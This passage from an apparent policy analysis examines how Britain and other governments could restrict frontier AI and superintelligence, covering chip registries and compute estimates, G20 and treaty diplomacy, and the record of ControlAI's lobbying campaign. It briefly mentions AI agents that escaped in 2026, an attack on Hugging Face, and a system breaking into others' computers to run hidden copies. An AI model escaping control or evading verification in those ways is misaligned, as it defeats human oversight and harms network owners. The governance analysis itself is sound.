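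Data centres are harder to move than researchers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will bring them under British security rules, according to the Prime Minister's Office, and an inspector can visit a data centre whatever the nationality of the company renting it. But a developer that disliked the rules could rent computers in another country. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI clusters it had tracked and China about 15 per cent, leaving about a tenth for all other countries. The British government is trying to attract investment and has announced five AI growth zones to speed up the building of data centres, which would also bring more computing power under a future regulator's authority.

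Parliament could also set conditions on sale, as the EU does, and forbid anyone, including companies with no British laboratory, to offer a frontier model in Britain until AISI had tested it. Britain produces a little over 3 per cent of world economic output. If a developer with annual revenue of $30 billion sold its products in proportion to each country's output, it would earn about $1 billion in Britain. It would presumably spend a few million dollars on tests to keep that income, but it would not give up a superintelligence project worth far more than $1 billion a year.

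Conditions on sale do not affect a model that its developer uses only inside its own offices in California. They are also hard to enforce against a company with no assets in Britain to seize. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American forum 4chan £20,000 for ignoring a request for information under the Online Safety Act. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in an American court, refused to pay. A Chinese developer that gave its model away could easily ignore a British regulator, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would find it harder because they have offices and customers in Britain.

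British public bodies spend roughly £400 billion a year on goods, services and building work. Ministers could require the supplier in every AI contract to give AISI early access to its models. They could do this sooner than Parliament could pass an Act, and could quickly drop the requirement if it went wrong. However, a company that wanted no government contracts could ignore it. The requirement would also be hard to enforce if only two or three companies could do the work and all of them refused.

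The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 makes it a crime for British citizens to help make chemical weapons, even in another country. Parliament could treat work on superintelligence the same way, and some British researchers in San Francisco might then resign or come home. But Britain could seldom arrest the others unless they returned to Britain, because the United States extradites people only for conduct that is a crime in both countries. The law would not apply to their American and Chinese colleagues.

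Criminal law is more useful against people in Britain who misuse a model, including an open-weight one that no regulator approved. The police can arrest somebody for planning an attack wherever the software came from. They could do much less to stop people from merely possessing a model, since its weights fit on a portable drive.

### How governments could check an agreement

Since Britain cannot reach every developer, a ban would have to be international, and each government would want proof that the others were obeying it. Most proposals start with chips, because training a frontier model takes a huge number of them and very few companies can make them. Belfield describes checks that governments could introduce in stages:

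1. Developers tell their government before a large training run and assess its risks.
2. Data centres report how they use their chips, and auditors compare the reports with what they find there.
3. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and a registry records who owns it.
4. Inspectors follow each chip from seller to buyer and make random visits to see that it is still where the registry says.

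Companies would not want inspectors to see what they were computing. Belfield cites a method that avoids this, in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to a randomly chosen chip. A chip busy with an undeclared training run cannot answer in time, so the auditor learns that it may be in use without learning what it is computing.

The registry would have gaps from the first day, because companies have already bought millions of advanced chips that somebody would have to find. The incentive Belfield proposes for joining is access to the best chips, which becomes less valuable to China as it makes more of its own. The United States and China would also have to let foreigners into the data centres they most want to keep secret.

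Falling training costs are a more serious problem, because they reduce the number of chips a cheat has to hide. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^27 operations to train. A modern AI chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and in practice might manage 40 per cent of that. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, one chip would do:

0.4 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations

The project would therefore need about 320,000 chips. If better methods go on halving the computing required every eight months, the rate that Epoch AI estimated in 2024, the number falls quickly:

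| Years after the first such model | Chips needed for 90 days | Electricity, at 1.4 kilowatts a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320,000 | 450 megawatts |
| 2 | 40,000 | 56 megawatts |
| 4 | 5,000 | 7 megawatts |

A site that uses 450 megawatts needs its own large grid connection, and its construction is visible by satellite, whereas a 7-megawatt site looks like any other data centre. A developer evading the rules could also spread the training over a year and use only a quarter as many chips, and newer chips would reduce the number further.

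On these figures, an agreement based on counting chips might work well for two years and poorly after four. It could still be worth having if researchers used the time to learn how to control such systems. The need for chips also limits what a country or company that breaks the agreement can do after training, since running thousands of copies of a model takes many computers. A chip registry might reveal those copies even if it didn't reveal the training, unless the system broke into other people's computers and ran there.

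### A coalition, the G20 and a convention

The MPs and peers who wrote to Andy Burnham in September wanted a coalition of willing states to come first. Lord Browne of Ladyton had proposed in his RUSI commentary that Britain should prohibit superintelligence at home and then persuade other states to join a global prohibition.

Some possible coalition members have shown interest in a milder policy. Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Australia has joined calls for human oversight. AISI coordinates a network of public bodies that study how to evaluate advanced AI. Baroness Lloyd of Effra told peers that the network includes Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore, the EU and the United States. A coalition could begin with the measures recommended in July by the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank. According to Free Press Journal's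 *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report, Calls For Global Rules On Frontier AI* (2026), these include common safety standards, tests before deployment and incident reports within 72 hours.

Britain, the EU, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce more than a quarter of the world's output, so a developer would find it much harder to leave all these markets than to leave only Britain's. They also have power over the supply of chips, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced ones. But Dutch controls on those machines have so far followed American policy. Using such controls against American developers would start a serious trade dispute, and none of these governments has proposed it.

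Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at its November 2027 summit, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit in December 2026. The first of the compact's four principles is that AI does what people want and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit. In a written answer on 27 November, the Foreign Office said it would give full details of its priorities after the summit (UK Parliament).

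The timetable is slow for the danger Burnham describes. If the trend AISI measured continues, models will complete hacking tasks about five times as long by November 2027. Burnham accepts that governments may have to start introducing safeguards before then.

*The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the G20 also cannot compel anybody, although national governments often cite the language it agrees on. On 1 September a White House official said Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Canada planned to argue for more attention to public trust and safety. The G20 normally works by consensus, but in November 2025 the other members adopted a declaration in Johannesburg while the United States stayed away. They could act without it again in 2027, but a compact without the United States would leave out the country where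 most of the leading developers are.

*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the prime minister presents Britain as an honest broker. Beijing may find that hard to accept, because in his speech to the United Nations that week he also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). Britain's record on earlier agreements is also mixed, since it hosted the Bletchley summit but declined to sign the declaration that 60 countries supported in Paris in February 2025.

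With its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a call for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027. A convention is normally a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it and so is firmer than the political promises G20 leaders usually make. Britain has already helped to negotiate one AI treaty, the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It mostly leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, so it would have done little about the agents that escaped in 2026.

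In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead on safeguards against loss of control but needs the support of the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies among the obstacles.

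### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have made more progress than Neville-Jones expected in January, but almost all of it consists of statements. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in late September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. If an American company's agent attacked a Chinese network, Beijing might blame the American government, and the channel could help prevent that mistake. But it would not stop anyone from building such an agent. In the same week, Trump had called superintelligence a contest for the United States to win.

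Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

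The United States and China do not seem to have signed any agreement on AI in Shenzhen. Voice of America noted that the understanding Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither side has explained how it would work, and Washington was tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies at the same time. Even if both governments keep to it, requiring a person to approve missile strikes would not limit what AI companies may train.

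The talks still help Burnham a little. He wants an agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, and both leaders have now publicly accepted something close to that. He told MPs that "guardrails" were missing, and said he was borrowing the word from Trump (Byrne). Negotiators will find it harder to agree on who may inspect a data centre.

### Whether acting first helps

The history of bribery law offers some support for Browne's plan to start at home. In 1977 the United States made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. The companies complained that they were losing contracts to European rivals, some of which could deduct bribes from their taxes, so the law gave them a reason to want the same rule for everyone. Congress kept the law and in 1988 asked the president to seek an international agreement. In 1997 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries,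 and several other states signed a convention against bribery.

But it took 20 years, and the country that acted first had the world's largest economy. A strict British law would give Google DeepMind a reason to want similar rules for OpenAI and Anthropic. But DeepMind's owner would have to lobby for those rules in Washington, where it could just as easily ask for help against the British law.

The best argument for waiting is that a British law could weaken Britain's position in the talks. Britain has little computing power and only one of the leading developers, but AISI knows more about testing frontier models than almost any other public body, and Burnham is offering that expertise to other countries. If the law led American companies to stop cooperating, Britain would have less to offer. An agreed set of principles would also spare companies from complying with a different law in each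 country.

That argument is reasonable against a law far stricter than America's, but weaker against duties to test models and report incidents, because the White House already asks developers for much the same. AISI also lost access for a time in 2026, although Britain had passed no such law. A compact cannot bind a company until governments put it into their own laws. If Britain's duties began early in 2027, negotiators in November could see how many incidents companies had reported and which definitions had caused trouble. They would not have that evidence if every government waited for an agreement before legislating.

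A British ban on superintelligence would do less for the negotiations. It would show that a government was willing to go first, but other countries would notice that Britain was giving up something it was unlikely to build. Lord Markham's objection to a one-sided moratorium would apply in full. Parliament could meet that objection by passing a ban that takes effect only when the United States and China adopt equivalent ones. Demis Hassabis has offered to support a pause on similar terms. Such a ban might never take effect, but Britain would have a finished text to show other governments, and Google DeepMind would have no reason to leave in the meantime.

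## Whether the campaigns have changed votes, laws or opinion

By early December 2026 Parliament had neither banned superintelligence nor imposed duties on frontier developers, although ControlAI had been lobbying its members for two years. The Climate Change Act took about three and a half years from the start of its best-known campaign, so the lack of a law does not yet mean ControlAI has failed. Most of the evidence is about earlier steps, such as recruiting politicians and persuading the public.

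### ControlAI and eight earlier campaigns

The fullest assessment is the comparison that lgonza and a co-author published in May 2026. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also commented on their draft. The two writers disclose these ties and invite criticism.

They compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns, chosen for variety in method, size and subject. All eight were well known and fairly successful, which sets a high standard for ControlAI. But because the sample includes no failures, it cannot show how often a campaign starts well and then achieves nothing.

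About three ControlAI staff briefed British politicians in more than 160 meetings. About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed its statement after a meeting. That is a high rate for an organisation that started with no contacts in Parliament, but it excludes everyone who ignored the invitation, and politicians who agree to discuss human extinction are probably more sympathetic than those who do not. At 48.5 per cent, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so dozens of the 125 signatories probably signed by email or before their meeting began.

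ControlAI's figures can be roughly compared with those of three of the other campaigns. One of these, the People's Pledge, called for a referendum on leaving the European Union.

| Campaign | Who signed | Signatures a year | Staff working on Parliament | Signatures a year for each of them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, from 2024 | 125 members of the UK and devolved legislatures | 94 | About 3 | 31 | No law so far |
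| Zero Hour, from 2020 | 246 MPs and peers | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 | No law so far |
| People's Pledge, from 2011 | 87 MPs | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 | Contributed to the 2016 referendum |
| The Big Ask, from 2005 | 412 MPs | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 | Climate Change Act 2008 |

lgonza and the co-author conclude that ControlAI's method is among the most efficient. Their own figures suggest that Zero Hour may have done as well per member of staff. The People's Pledge also counted only MPs, whereas about 46 of ControlAI's signatories were MPs. Counting MPs alone, ControlAI recruited about 35 a year, well under half the rate of the People's Pledge. And the Big Ask, which won a major law, got the fewest signatures for each member of staff. Four campaigns are too few to prove much, but efficiency at collecting names does not seem to predict success.

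ControlAI's recruitment has also slowed. The technology site BGR reported 16 signatories in February 2025. The list grew by more than eight names a month until December, then by about five a month until May 2026. ControlAI may have reached the most willing politicians first, or its staff may have spent more time on debates and amendments.

A signature is weak evidence of influence, because a politician can sign and then do nothing. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a critic searched online for what five randomly chosen MPs who had signed had said about AI. The critic found a speech on superintelligence by Ben Lake, but for the other four found either nothing or comments on deepfakes, sexualised images or the climate effects of data centres. The sample was tiny, and an online search would miss private conversations with ministers. Other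 signatories have done far more, above all Alex Sobel, who proposed both the emergency shutdown amendment and the bill to ban superintelligence.

### Why one climate campaign won an Act and another has not

Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask campaign in May 2005. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than 100 organisations formed a coalition, and 64 per cent of MPs signed a parliamentary motion. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch. Zero Hour wants a further law on climate and nature. It has the support of 192 MPs and 54 peers, about four times as many MPs as ControlAI had in May, but Parliament has not passed the law.

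Competition between the parties probably helped the Big Ask most. David Cameron became Conservative leader in December 2005, used the environment to change his party's image and joined the call for a bill. Labour ministers then risked looking less green than the Conservatives. In October 2006 the Stern Review, which the Treasury had commissioned, argued that dealing with climate change would cost less than ignoring it. The Act required little of the government at first, because it mostly set distant targets for future ministers to meet.

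Zero Hour began after Parliament had passed that Act and adopted a net zero target, so ministers could reply that the law already dealt with the problem. In January 2025 Labour MPs voted to adjourn the debate on a private member's bill based on Zero Hour's proposals, so the House never voted on the bill itself.

Campaigners for an AI law have some of the Big Ask's advantages. Labour has already promised a law, a Commons committee has listed what it might contain, and AISI has warned the prime minister about the risks. But no opposition leader seems to be competing with Andy Burnham to regulate AI first. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent politicians just over 10,000 emails by May, far fewer than the Big Ask's supporters wrote. An AI law would also immediately impose costs on companies whose investment and cooperation ministers want.

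### Who gets to see ministers

ControlAI mostly meets backbenchers, while the companies mostly meet ministers. lgonza and a co-author used the government's published records to count at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry from October 2024 to December 2025. ControlAI had about one. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1 across 350 meetings. Google and DeepMind accounted for 37 of those meetings.

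The compilers admit that the figures are incomplete because the records leave out informal contact and meetings with special advisers. They also accept that ministerial meetings and briefings for backbenchers are not directly comparable, and that ministers are supposed to meet companies. A count of meetings does not show what anyone asked for. Some were probably about data centres or investment, and the companies disagree with each other about regulation. The figures show that ministers heard from the industry far more often than from its critics, which is a plausible reason for their caution but does not prove that lobbying stopped the promised bill.

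### What people tell pollsters

British polls have found large majorities for strict rules, but ControlAI paid for the best-known ones. *Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI* (Perrigo, 2025) reported a YouGov poll in February 2025, two months after the parliamentary campaign began. Of 2,344 adults, 87 per cent supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60 per cent wanted to ban the development of "smarter-than-human" models (Slashdot, *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*, 2025). Only 9 per cent trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest on AI regulation.

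ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports 73 per cent support for halting the "quick development" of superintelligence. With that wording, someone who wants slower development could agree and still oppose a ban. Support was 71 per cent for licensing and 74 per cent for making AISI a regulator.

In an Australian survey reported in Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026), which the charitable foundation produced for its own campaign, the most popular option was a "balanced" approach that would keep people safe and allow innovation. When the researchers removed that option and offered only minimal or strict rules, 69 per cent chose strict rules. British polls that ask only whether people support a rule may therefore overstate support for strict regulation.

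ControlAI's campaign in Parliament did not create this support. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* describes an earlier YouGov survey, apparently from October 2023, in which 60 per cent already backed an international treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI. The 2025 question was about a ban, without mention of a treaty, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the question since the summer of 2026, when a change of opinion would have been most likely.

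People can also support a policy without caring much about it, and a minister loses few votes by ignoring a popular policy if hardly anyone votes on it. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns for public engagement on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including Britain. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

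### Whether extinction is a persuasive message

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which warnings about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall. They ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

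This method measures only relative preference. Someone who found all 18 messages moving would still have to reject some, and nobody in the study had to sign a petition. With three messages per theme, one badly written message can change the result, as happened with mental health. The finding is still a good reason not to lead a mass campaign with extinction. It is less relevant to private meetings with politicians, who have time to ask questions and whose job includes preparing for unlikely disasters.

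A recent incident can make the danger more believable. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which Americans turned a dial to rate a speech as they listened. In July the speech cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had never heard of. Both groups then took catastrophic risks much more seriously.

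The researchers changed other parts of the speech at the same time, and focus groups are small, so the story may not account for all of the improvement. The July groups had already supported all six proposed policies, including incident reports and a kill switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives also preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Campaigners may therefore be able to win support for legal duties without first persuading people that AI could kill everyone. The six policies did not include a ban on superintelligence, which is harder to justify without that belief.

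Campaigners can warn about both present harms and extinction. Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments that reading about extinction did not make people less worried about present harms, and the speech in the focus groups discussed jobs and children before catastrophe. But a campaign about jobs may lead to a law about jobs, which would do little to keep an AI system under control.

### The American midterms

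The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and analysts disagree about how much AI had to do with it. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a pre-election poll in which fewer than 0.5 per cent named AI or data centres as their most important issue. After the vote, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said AI had come last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1 per cent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*).

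These results are compatible, because a voter can call several issues major factors but name only one as the most important. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more people cited corruption, the cost of living and other issues than AI. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped the Democrats. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided votes only in some local contests. The polls fit Hashim's view better, though a small group of committed voters can swing a close race.

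The clearest local evidence comes from votes on data centres, whose opponents won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, in Republican and Democratic areas alike. Mills lists electricity bills, water and the environment among people's objections. These votes are poor evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence, although one campaign advertisement in Montana featured a safety researcher warning of human extinction.

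Super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, spent more than $70 million on AI in the election. Gage attributes $27.9 million to the network that wants light regulation and to its allies, and $44.4 million to groups that want more safeguards. Public First, one of the largest groups that want more safeguards, has significant backing from Anthropic, so the spending was partly a contest between AI companies.

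Both sides spent heavily on candidates who lost. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the pro-industry network spent $4.8 million on a losing Republican Senate candidate. Public First spent about $15 million backing Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary in the state, but he lost to a rival who had also campaigned on AI safety. Another group that favours regulation, Tomorrow Together, won all six of its races. But the Democrats did better than almost anyone had predicted, so a group that opposed Republicans would have done well whatever its position on AI.

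The result may still lead to a law. Hashim expects Congress to pass something stronger than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, perhaps requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models, though President Trump could veto it. Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters backed guardrails, but as a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, she has an interest in reading the result that way. If Congress passes a strong law, voters who were thinking mainly about prices and corruption will have helped bring it about.

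### What the campaigns caused

ControlAI can confidently claim some results. It helped Lord Fairfax and Lord Hunt with their debates and drafted Sobel's bill, which would probably not exist in its present form otherwise. It had recruited its 125 signatories by May 2026, so the escapes that summer cannot explain the signatures. Some signatories might have reached the same view from news coverage, as lgonza and the co-author concede, but so many are unlikely to have signed the same statement without being asked.

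PauseAI was also active, helping Iqbal Mohamed with the Westminster Hall debate. *One year of PauseAI UK* lists the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill among the subjects of the group's work.

There is much less evidence that the campaign changed government policy. During 2025, when ControlAI gained most of its signatures, ministers moved away from the bill Labour had promised. They did not propose new powers over AI security until October 2026, after the summer's incidents, and Burnham set out his safety principles the following month. The timing suggests that the incidents influenced ministers more than the signatures did.

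The American evidence is similar. lgonza and the co-author say that ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 offices in about nine months, using the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff. Those meetings may have helped the bills that followed. But Sanders and Casar relied mainly on the OpenAI incident to argue for their ban, and California had passed its frontier law in 2025.

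The campaign may have mattered less directly, by preparing politicians to respond when something went wrong. Sobel had proposed his emergency shutdown power four months before the attack on Hugging Face, and his bill won public support from dozens of parliamentarians within days. Researchers could test this explanation by using Parliament's published records to count how often MPs raised loss of control before and after the summer, and comparing those ControlAI had briefed by May 2026 with similar MPs it had not yet reached.
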